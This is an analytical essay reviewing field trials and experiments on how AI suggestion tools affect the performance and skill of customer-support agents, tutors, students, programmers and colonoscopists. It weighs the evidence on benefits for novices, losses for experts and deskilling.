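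The pass rate among lower-rated tutors was 56 per cent without the tool and 65 per cent with it. Among less experienced tutors, it was 61 and 68 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker tutors benefited most, but their statistical test is less decisive. The lowest-rated third gained 5.9 percentage points more than the highest-rated third, with a standard error of 3.6, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The estimate and standard error were the same when tutors were compared by experience. The trial is therefore better evidence that the tool helped than that it helped novices more. Its experienced tutors also weren't veterans, since the average tutor had been with the company for less than two years.

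Tutors used the tool in about 29 per cent of the sessions where they could have. If having access made no difference in the other sessions, using it raised the pass rate by about 14 percentage points. That assumption would fail if tutors learned good questions from the tool and then asked them in sessions where they didn't use it.

### What the tutors did differently

Wang and colleagues used software to classify about 241,000 of the tutors' messages. Tutors with access to the tool were roughly 10 per cent more likely to ask students to explain their reasoning, and roughly 10 per cent less likely to offer generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" Only about 3 per cent of messages asked for an explanation, so a 10 per cent increase comes to about one extra request every six lessons, which seems too small to account for the whole improvement in pass rates.

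The highest-rated tutors also changed how they taught, asking more questions to guide students' thinking and giving away fewer answers. Yet for tutors in the top third on both rating and experience, the estimated gain in pass rates was only 0.2 percentage points. Perhaps their students were already getting what they needed, or perhaps a short test at the end of a lesson is a poor measure of the benefits of better questions.

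Wang and colleagues found no effect on students' year-end mathematics scores, but they had little chance of detecting one. Most students rarely met a tutor who had the tool, and the expected benefit was small even with more exposure. Over 30 sessions, a gain of four percentage points in the chance of passing each session's exit ticket means 1.2 more tickets passed. In an earlier year, each additional ticket passed was associated with a year-end score 0.02 standard deviations higher, so the expected gain is 0.024 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that detecting an effect that small would take about 16,000 students. They did not test whether tutors kept any skill they gained, and left that to future work.

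Tutors rated whether they had become better, over the past three months, at helping students fix mistakes. Those without the tool averaged 4.6 out of 5, between "slightly more effective" and "a lot more effective", and those with it gave almost exactly the same rating. The survey in which crisis-line counsellors credited their tool with improving their skills had no comparison group, and people who do a job for three months tend to feel they are getting better at it.

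### When the best helpers do worse

At the software company, the top fifth of agents resolved a slightly smaller share of issues once they had the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

Top agents nevertheless followed more suggestions over time, as did agents with long service. Those with over a year in the job started by following 30 per cent, against 37 per cent for the newest, and caught up within five months. The researchers say this could be over-reliance. Pay may also have mattered, because agents earned bonuses for handling more chats per hour. The company uses top agents' chats to train later versions of the tool, so if those agents stop writing their own replies, there will be less new material to train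 the next version on.

Some of the decline could be regression to the mean. A top group chosen on past results will include some people who were merely lucky, and their results will tend to fall afterwards with or without the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting issues resolved per hour for strong, middling and weak agents. They saw no sign of it, but that plot measures speed, and the decline was in quality. The results by length of service are more convincing, because luck doesn't decide how long someone has been in a job. They also show a small fall in quality among the longest-serving agents.

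Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a larger decline in a randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The four-week trial, in early 2024, covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who handled about 2.56 million chats about issues such as refunds and returns. The assistant worked only at the start of a chat, when it suggested what the problem was and what to do next.

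On average, agents with access identified the customer's problem 8 per cent faster, and customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. Access didn't change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 per cent of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules determined what an agent could offer, and that the assistant didn't change those rules. An agent could diagnose a refused refund faster and explain it more pleasantly but still be unable to grant it.

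The researchers also divided agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the tool raised the ratings of the weakest fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the strongest fifth by 0.28. Customers of the strongest agents also came back with the same problem 0.9 percentage points more often.

### Did the tool disrupt multitasking?

Alibaba's agents usually had two or three chats open at once, and Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the best agents switched between them. They estimate that a top agent who went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat would spend about 24 per cent longer in other chats before returning, and take about 9 per cent longer to reply. Customers would be 3.5 percentage points more likely to make contact again within ten minutes. Top agents used the assistant in 18 per cent of chats, so the real changes were about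 a fifth as large.

The delays came in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant's contribution. A quick opening may have freed the agent to start on another customer while the first one waited. When top agents left a chat, they went to work on the opening of another half the time. However, the weakest agents did this even more often (60 per cent of the time), and their ratings went up. The finding on time spent away is also statistically weak, and Ni and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

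They considered over-reliance as an alternative explanation and thought it unlikely, because the best agents used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest. That is a reasonable argument against heavy dependence, but it doesn't rule out that the few suggestions the best agents took were worse than what they would have written themselves.

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem here than in the software company. Customers rated only about 15 per cent of chats, so the average agent's place in the ranking depended on about 37 ratings. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8, so chance would typically shift an agent's average by about 0.3 points. Among agents with the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80 points in the weakest fifth and fell by 0.16 in the strongest fifth. These changes are close to the estimated effects.

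Comparing top agents who had the assistant with top agents who didn't would remove this problem. But the analysis by fifths seems to use one time trend for all agents, which would not remove it. So part of the weak agents' improvement and part of the strong agents' decline may be due to chance. This objection applies less to the slower replies and repeat contacts, because the researchers didn't rank agents on those measures.

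### A simple formula for the gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a tool depends on how its abilities compare with the worker's own. A small model makes this precise. Let q be the average quality of the replies a helper writes alone, s the average quality of the suggestions, and a the share of replies that the helper takes from the tool. With the tool, the helper's average quality is

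(1 − a)q + as = q + a(s − q)

and the gain is a(s − q).

Here is an invented example in which the suggestions score 70 and both helpers take half of them:

| | Alone (q) | Suggestions (s) | Share adopted (a) | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 70 | 0.5 | 60 | +10 |
| Expert | 80 | 70 | 0.5 | 75 | −5 |

The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15. The expert loses because the suggestions are worse than the expert's own replies. With a better tool whose suggestions scored 90, the novice would gain 20 points and the expert 5. The tools in these studies date from 2020 to 2024, so top agents may not see the same losses with newer models.

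Helpers are also better at some problems than others. In the software company, the tool shortened chats by about 10 per cent on the most common topics and about 14 per cent on moderately rare ones. It shortened chats on the rarest topics by 11 per cent, probably because these were rare in the tool's training data too. It saved each agent the most time on the problems they had met least often. A counsellor with ten years' experience may be close to a novice with their first client who gambles, and could gain from a suggested reply there, even if one would be useless to them in a chat about exams.

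The Alibaba results can be used to test the formula roughly. If the gain is a(s − q), then dividing a group's effect on ratings by the share of chats in which its agents used a suggestion, and adding the group's earlier rating, should give the quality of the suggestions. Every group had the same assistant, so the result should be about the same for each. The last column below shows this calculation, based on figures from Ni and colleagues.

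| Agents, by earlier ratings | Earlier rating | Share of chats using a suggestion | Effect of access on rating | Implied quality of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 2.18 | 39.3% | +0.81 | 4.3 |
| Second | 2.88 | 25.3% | +0.19 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 3.27 | 21.9% | +0.08 | 3.6 |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 18.0% | −0.02 | 3.5 |
| Strongest fifth | 4.01 | 18.3% | −0.28 | 2.5 |

The three middle groups give similar results, but the weakest and strongest do not. For the formula to hold, the same assistant's suggestions would have to be excellent for the worst agents and poor for the best, so something else must have affected those two groups. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, and disrupted multitasking could account for some of the strongest group's loss. A good opening might also have improved the rest of a weak agent's chat. The similar results in the middle are weaker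 evidence for the formula because 3.5 is also the average rating of all agents, and chance alone would pull every group toward that average.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that helpers take suggestions regardless of quality. Suppose half the suggestions score 90 and half score 50, so the average is still 70. An expert at 80 who takes only the good ones gains 5 points instead of losing 5. A helper who could always tell which suggestions were better than their own replies would lose only the time spent reading them.

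The best agents at Alibaba used the tool less than the weakest, but seem to have been only slightly better at choosing when to use it. Ni and colleagues checked whether each suggestion concerned the same type of problem that the agent eventually recorded. Top agents used 19.7 per cent of the suggestions that matched and 15.5 per cent of those that didn't. The weakest agents used 40.4 and 37.0 per cent. The check relied on keywords, so some suggestions counted as mismatches may have been usable.

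Quality also has more than one dimension. A draft may be warmer than the counsellor's own reply but miss what the client said yesterday. If the counsellor keeps the warm opening and adds the missing detail, the result can be better than either the draft or the reply the counsellor would have written alone, which the formula doesn't allow for. The formula also leaves out time. Most of the benefit in the software company came from speed, and an organisation can use the saved minutes to help more clients or write more careful replies.

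The most important omission is learning, because q can change while the tool is in use. Suppose the novice in the example improves from 50 to 65. The gain from the tool falls from 10 points to 2.5, although the messages are getting better. If the novice stays at 50 because the tool is doing the work, the gain stays at 10. If the expert's skill slips from 80 to 60, the tool's effect changes from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 5. The gain therefore rises as users' unaided skill falls, and a manager who tracks only the gain could mistake deskilling for success.

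### The expertise reversal effect

Long before these tools existed, Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed studies in which teaching methods that worked very well for inexperienced learners lost their benefit for more experienced ones, or even did harm. Worked examples are a typical form of such guidance. A beginner in algebra often learns more from studying a solved equation than from trying to solve one, but after some practice the advantage can disappear and then reverse.

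The usual explanation is that people can hold only a small amount of information in working memory at once. A beginner who has to search for a method has little capacity left to understand it, so a worked example helps. A more advanced learner already has a method, so reading the example and reconciling it with what they know takes attention away from the problem.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a recent meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which drew on 60 studies and 176 effect sizes. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" in this research means narrow knowledge of a particular task, not high-level professional expertise. The "expert" might be a pupil who has practised one kind of equation for a few weeks. This research also usually measures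 what people learn from a lesson, whereas the studies of agents and tutors measured how well people worked while they had help.

The losses among top customer-support agents resemble the expertise reversal effect but may have a different cause. In the formula, a suggestion harms an expert only if the expert uses it. If working memory is the problem, even a good suggestion can do harm, because the expert has to read it while trying to think of something else.

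The Alibaba trial gives little support to the second idea. Some agents had access to the assistant but never used a suggestion, and neither their speed nor their ratings clearly changed. But they may have learned to ignore the suggestions, and not all of them were top performers. Top agents took 6.4 seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, compared with 7.7 for the weakest, and they were no slower to reply at the start of a chat, when the suggestions appeared. Refund queries are fairly simple, though, and reading a draft might be more disruptive to a counsellor who is trying to work out what a distressed client has left unsaid.

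### Where experts could gain more

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that computers and the internet made skilled workers more productive and widened differences in pay. Ni and colleagues cite warnings in two papers that generative AI may also favour experienced workers where it builds on what they already know. One of these papers, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, uses résumés and job postings, so it concerns hiring rather than who does better work with the tool.

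Even at Alibaba, the weakest agents didn't gain most on every measure. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 11.5 per cent in the middle fifth of agents, but only 6.6 per cent in the weakest fifth, who used it most, and 4.0 per cent in the strongest. One possible reason is that a correct diagnosis saves little time unless the agent knows enough to recognise it.

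With selective adoption, the formula shows how experts could gain more than novices. Suppose half of a tool's suggestions score 95 and half score 15. A novice who scores 50 without the tool, can't tell good suggestions from bad, and takes half at random gains 2.5 points on average. An expert who scores 80 without it and takes only the good ones gains 7.5. Experts should gain more when suggestions vary widely in quality and it takes knowledge to see which are good. They should also gain more when a suggestion is only a starting point and its value depends on what the helper does with it.

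Technical support and primary-school mathematics mostly lack these features. Many of the questions are routine, the answers are known, and both tools are based on the practice of skilled workers, so a novice who accepts a suggestion without much thought will usually do all right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a contrasting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants did better work with GPT-4 on tasks within the model's abilities but could do worse on tasks beyond them. On the latter tasks, someone has to notice that the suggestion is wrong.

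A new volunteer on a crisis line could gain a lot from a decent draft in the many chats that call for patience and a kind, clear reply, but still do worse in the few where the draft misses an indirect mention of suicide.

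## What novices can do when the suggestions are taken away

Taking a tool away can show whether it has taught a helper anything. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the reply-suggestion tool sometimes crashed, and agents still worked faster during the crashes than they had before they got it. Researchers have also taken AI away in randomised trials on other tasks. People who had used it mostly did worse than people who never had it, but in one carefully supervised trial they did better.

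### Software outages in customer support

The company's outages lasted anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and almost every chat went without suggestions. (Even on a normal day 30 to 40 per cent of chats had none, because the tool didn't respond to every message.)

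An outage tests unaided skill because agents must keep serving customers without the tool. Agents who learned from the suggestions should still be faster than they were before they had the tool. Those who only copied the suggestions should return to their old speed, and those who lost skill should be slower than that.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats because they couldn't tell whether an individual chat had solved the customer's problem. Chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter than before agents had the tool when no outage was reported, and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages.

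Agents who had used the tool for a month were not much faster during an outage than before they got it, but after three months they were. When the tool was working, agents sped up straight away and then stayed at about the same speed. This makes sense if suggestions help agents at once but agents take months to learn from them.

Agents who followed the suggestions closely in their first month with the tool became much faster during its outages, while those who often ignored them didn't improve even after long access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that agents have to try a suggestion, such as a warmer tone or a pause to sum up, to find out how customers react. The suggestions were also more specific than the company's usual coaching, a short weekly session in which managers often just told agents to work faster.

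Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the tool produced durable learning. But the gain was larger during outages than when the tool was working. Differences in the chats are a more likely explanation than the suggestions slowing agents down. The researchers warn that outages were rare and not necessarily random, and that the estimates are noisy. If an outage came at a quiet hour, agents may have had fewer chats open and finished each one sooner.

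Some agents also kept the tool during an outage, since a crash might affect only people who logged in after it or who used one server. The researchers looked at periods when a large share of chats lost suggestions, so their outage figures may include some chats that still had suggestions.

Ordinary experience could explain part of the gain, since most people get faster after three more months in a job. If so, the agents who ignored the suggestions should have got faster too. Comparing them with the agents who followed the suggestions isn't conclusive, though, because agents decided how far to follow the tool. New agents followed it slightly more than long-serving ones and also had more to learn.

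An outage of an hour or two is too short to show how long a skill lasts. Agents might remember wording from that morning's suggestions or paste in replies they had saved. Shorter chats also aren't necessarily better.

The outages are fairly good evidence that these agents were no slower without the tool than before they first had it, but weaker evidence that they learned from it. The outages provide less evidence about complete beginners, because agents who had the tool from their first day have no earlier speed to compare against.

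### Worse results in mathematics, code and reading

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, because the researchers decide who gets AI and everyone takes the same test afterwards. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such trial at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

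Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, which would solve a problem if asked. Others used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and the rest had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. Fan reports that students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the no-AI group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127 per cent higher than the no-AI group in practice, with no detectable loss in the exam.

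These percentages are relative to the students without AI. If those students had averaged 30 out of 100 in practice (an invented figure), students with the chatbot would have averaged about 44 and those with the tutor about 68. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but brought no reported gain in the exam. The trial could have missed a small loss, so it doesn't prove that the tutor was harmless.

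An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" and that those who succeeded did worse on their own. The students don't seem to have noticed, since Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about what they had learned.

The next trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), involved people learning something new at work. Its participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, so they were novices only at Trio. All the participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had a chat assistant that could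 write all the code if asked.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those who hadn't scored 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study. The often-quoted "17 per cent lower" is therefore a gap in percentage points, equal to about a quarter of the score of those who hadn't used the assistant. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74.

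Participants with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but chance could explain the difference, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 participants without it ran out of time. Those without it learned more even though they completed slightly less.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need for checking AI output. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

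In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems, and in the third they answered questions about short texts. Half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, it already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the AI was removed, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. They could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

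| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying, so 97 per cent of the AI group stayed in and only 74 per cent of the other group did. In the improved version, the researchers used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude. The difference in solving shrank from d = −0.45 to d = −0.20, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment had larger effects but fewer participants.

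Participants had already shown they could do easy fractions, so ten minutes with AI is unlikely to have erased what they knew. They may have missed the practice that prepared others for the harder problems, or become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. Annoyance at losing the AI without warning could have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect would last a day.

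### A trial in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had an introductory text and could search the web. One group could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account open, which about 70 per cent of that group used.

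They then took a five-question test without AI. A week later they came back, took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, both unaided. They had not been told to expect either task. Staff watched the room throughout.

Students without AI averaged 56.3 per cent on the first test, and those with access to it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (d = 0.28). On the second test, a week later, the non-AI group averaged 50.0 per cent and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (d = 0.21). The AI group kept 54 per cent of its lead in percentage points, but about three-quarters of it in standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out. Fan cites an earlier version of the results, in which the first gain was 0.27 standard deviations and most of it remained.

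The later result is less certain than the first, because a difference that large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time even if AI had no effect. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in also rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. This supports the later result, although chance could explain this difference too.

Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding students who later admitted breaking them cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15. Neither staff nor students reported any violations in the second session.

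What they had to learn may partly explain why these students learned more while the Turkish students and the programmers learned less. Someone can learn facts about carbon capture by reading a clear explanation, but learning to solve equations or find a bug takes practice. These students also had a reason to learn, because each correct answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. The programmers received a flat fee, and Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could.

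Most of the students also used the full 35 minutes, with or without AI. Those with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. In a workplace, the time a tool saves may go to the next client instead.

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 14 other experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so theirs is not an isolated case. However, many studies in this field test AI adapted for teaching, and an average can hide serious harm from particular designs. Fan describes an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

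### Why good work with the tool is a poor guide

A supervisor usually sees only the messages that a novice writes with the tool. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested how well assisted work predicts unaided work. They had 124 adults solve puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Everyone first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, 82 of them could ask for help, and then everyone worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point.

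The researchers measured how many objects each person placed correctly per minute and used performance in the middle period to predict performance in the last. On average, the prediction was 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for those who hadn't. The researchers had fitted one prediction to everyone, so an overestimate for one group had to come with an underestimate for the other. In the last period, people who had asked for help averaged 3.42 objects per minute, and the rest averaged 3.86.

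The overestimate arises because an assisted score reflects both the helper's ability and the tool's. A helper whose replies average 70 might score 70 alone and ignore the tool, or might score 40 alone and take three-quarters of their replies from suggestions that score 80. A supervisor who sees only the average can't tell these two helpers apart.

The error in the puzzles was modest, but each request revealed only one object in six, whereas a full draft supplies the whole reply. In the Turkish study, where the ordinary chatbot would supply a complete solution, the students who scored highest in practice were not the ones who scored highest without help.

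Wu and colleagues also randomly varied the price of help, but this produced weaker evidence. From the first period to the last, people with no access improved by 1.95 objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between cheap help and no access was not statistically significant. At the end, all groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no access.

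Asking people how much they have learned doesn't reliably correct for this. The Turkish students overestimated their learning, but the programmers who used AI reported, correctly, that they had learned less than the others.

### Does asking for explanations protect learning?

A common explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they ask AI to explain things and don't learn when they ask it for answers. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how programmers used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six patterns:

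| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
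| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as programmers who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33 per cent. Even if the table reflects cause and effect, asking for explanations only kept scores from falling below those of programmers without AI. With so few people in each row, one or two unusual participants could also change the pattern.

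Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the improved version of their fraction experiment. People who said they mainly used the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who said they mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI (77 per cent). The group that used it for answers also skipped more problems.

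But people chose how to use the AI, and stronger learners may choose differently from weaker ones. Suppose half of a group are strong learners who would score 80 and half are weaker learners who would score 60, however they used the AI. If 80 per cent of the strong learners and 20 per cent of the weaker ones ask for explanations, those who ask will average 76 and the rest 64, a gap of 12 points even though explanations have no effect on scores.

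Liu and colleagues checked for such differences on the pretest and found none that were statistically significant, but their results suggest that the pretest missed something. People who had access to the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than people who had no access. AI can't have caused that gap if neither group used it. Most likely, those who ignored it were better at fractions or more determined, and a pretest of three easy problems was too crude to show it. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

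In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve slightly more slowly. There was no clear link among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds select people who use AI alongside their own practice rather than instead of it.

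The distinction between using AI for explanations and using it for answers is also too simple. Contractor and Reyes read students' chats and found that 27 per cent of AI users had the AI both explain things and write for them. On both tests, these students outscored the no-AI group by at least as much as students who used AI only as a tutor. Students who only had AI do the work for them scored below the no-AI group a week later, but they made up just 9 per cent of users, probably fewer than ten people, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

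After allowing for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted improvement in the puzzle study, but the number of requests didn't. An extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and about 2.5 per cent faster answers. This fits the idea that improvement depends on a person's own effort, but people chose how long to work alone, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

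Experiments that randomly assign people to a style of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners away from having the AI do the work, for example by giving them a tutor that withheld answers or requiring them to take notes. In four of the six, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than learners who used the same AI without steering. In another, a tutor designed to support learning did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores.

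How people use AI probably affects what they learn, although comparisons between self-chosen styles may exaggerate the effect. Steering how people use AI also has to be compared with giving them no AI. In the Turkish trial, the hint-giving tutor's advantage over the ordinary chatbot was 0.18 standard deviations, which removed the detectable loss relative to no AI but produced no detectable gain.

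### From mathematics and code to conversation

Customer support is the closest of these tasks to counselling, and agents seem to have kept a benefit from the suggestions during outages. One reason may be that an agent who sends a suggested question sees what the customer writes back, whereas a student who copies the answer to a fraction problem has finished with it. A novice counsellor might learn from drafts in the same way, but would find it harder to tell whether a reply had helped. A distressed client who replies "ok" may feel understood or may have given up, while an agent can find out whether a customer's password works.

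Beginners may also learn from good examples, as they do from worked solutions in algebra. A volunteer who has never seen a reflective reply could learn something from reading ten. But the tool on the Indian crisis line drafts replies without explaining them. If it is explanations that protect learning, a counsellor who receives only wording is more like the programmers who had AI write their code than like those who asked about concepts.

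Suggestions may also teach some parts of a helper's job better than others. Learning which services take referrals, or what a refund policy allows, resembles the fact-learning in the Middlebury trial, so suggestions might teach it well. Recovering after a client rejects a first attempt at sympathy is more like finding a bug, a skill that improved more in the programmers who had to deal with their own errors.

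Studies of professional writing, which has no single right answer, have had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment in which people used AI for short pieces such as a welcoming email or a performance review. Their writing improved while they used it, but they wrote no better afterwards without it.

Yao also describes a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the trial included 133 lawyers in 11 firms and that junior lawyers gained most while they had the AI. When the lawyers later worked without it, only the senior ones did better than colleagues who had never had it. The juniors' average was no higher, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Some novices can therefore fall behind without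 it showing in the average.

In a University of Minnesota trial, law students who used AI early in a legal task performed better later, even without it, according to Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The comparison group also had AI, but only for final editing, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. The trial therefore compares early use of AI with late use, and can't show what the students would have learned without any AI.

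Nobody has given novice counsellors suggested replies for some months and then compared their unaided skill with that of similar novices who wrote everything themselves. The HAILEY and Tutor CoPilot trials didn't include an unaided test afterwards, and the counsellor-training trials that did measure unaided skill used simulated clients. Until someone runs that experiment, a supervisor shouldn't assume that a volunteer who sends good messages with suggested drafts could manage a shift on the phones.

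## Whether experienced professionals lose skills they already had

Experienced counsellors who spend years approving AI drafts could gradually lose the ability to answer distressed clients themselves. The most direct evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that Polish doctors with decades of experience detected fewer growths without AI once they had begun using it on other days. However, the study has serious weaknesses, and researchers in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

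### How an established skill could decline

When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other things. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. According to Bjork and Bjork, a well-learned skill has high storage strength, which slows forgetting, so an expert who stops practising should get worse only gradually.

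Attention can change much faster than skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. In another, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was marking polyps. The doctors were searching less, though presumably they still knew how to search.

People also learn from their own mistakes. A counsellor who writes a clumsy reply and sees the client go quiet has a reason to write differently next time. If the software drafted the reply, the counsellor may blame the software instead. And if good drafts prevent clumsy replies, the counsellor never finds out that their own would have been clumsy.

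Answering a client takes at least four skills: listening, judging risk, choosing a strategy and composing the sentences. A full draft takes over the composing and most of the choice of strategy, because a helper given a draft that ends in a question will ask one unless they rewrite it. Listening, which in chat means reading closely and remembering, remains the helper's job, as does judging risk. But a helper can skim the client's message and still feel able to say whether a draft sounds right, and if the drafts usually include the safety question, the helper may stop thinking of it.

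### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so they used the software on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures from roughly the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software.

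The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before the software was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, working without it, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 procedures, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

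The most serious findings did not become rarer. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per procedure in both periods, and found cancer in six procedures before and eight after. There were too few of these findings to rule out a change.

The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, though the men's fall could easily be chance. Rates also fell further at centres where they had started higher, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean.

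### Was the software to blame?

The number of procedures rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 after (734 with AI and 648 without), excluding the first 100 at each centre. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found less whether or not they used AI. He adds that new technology often changes how a clinic works in other ways, which the study didn't measure.

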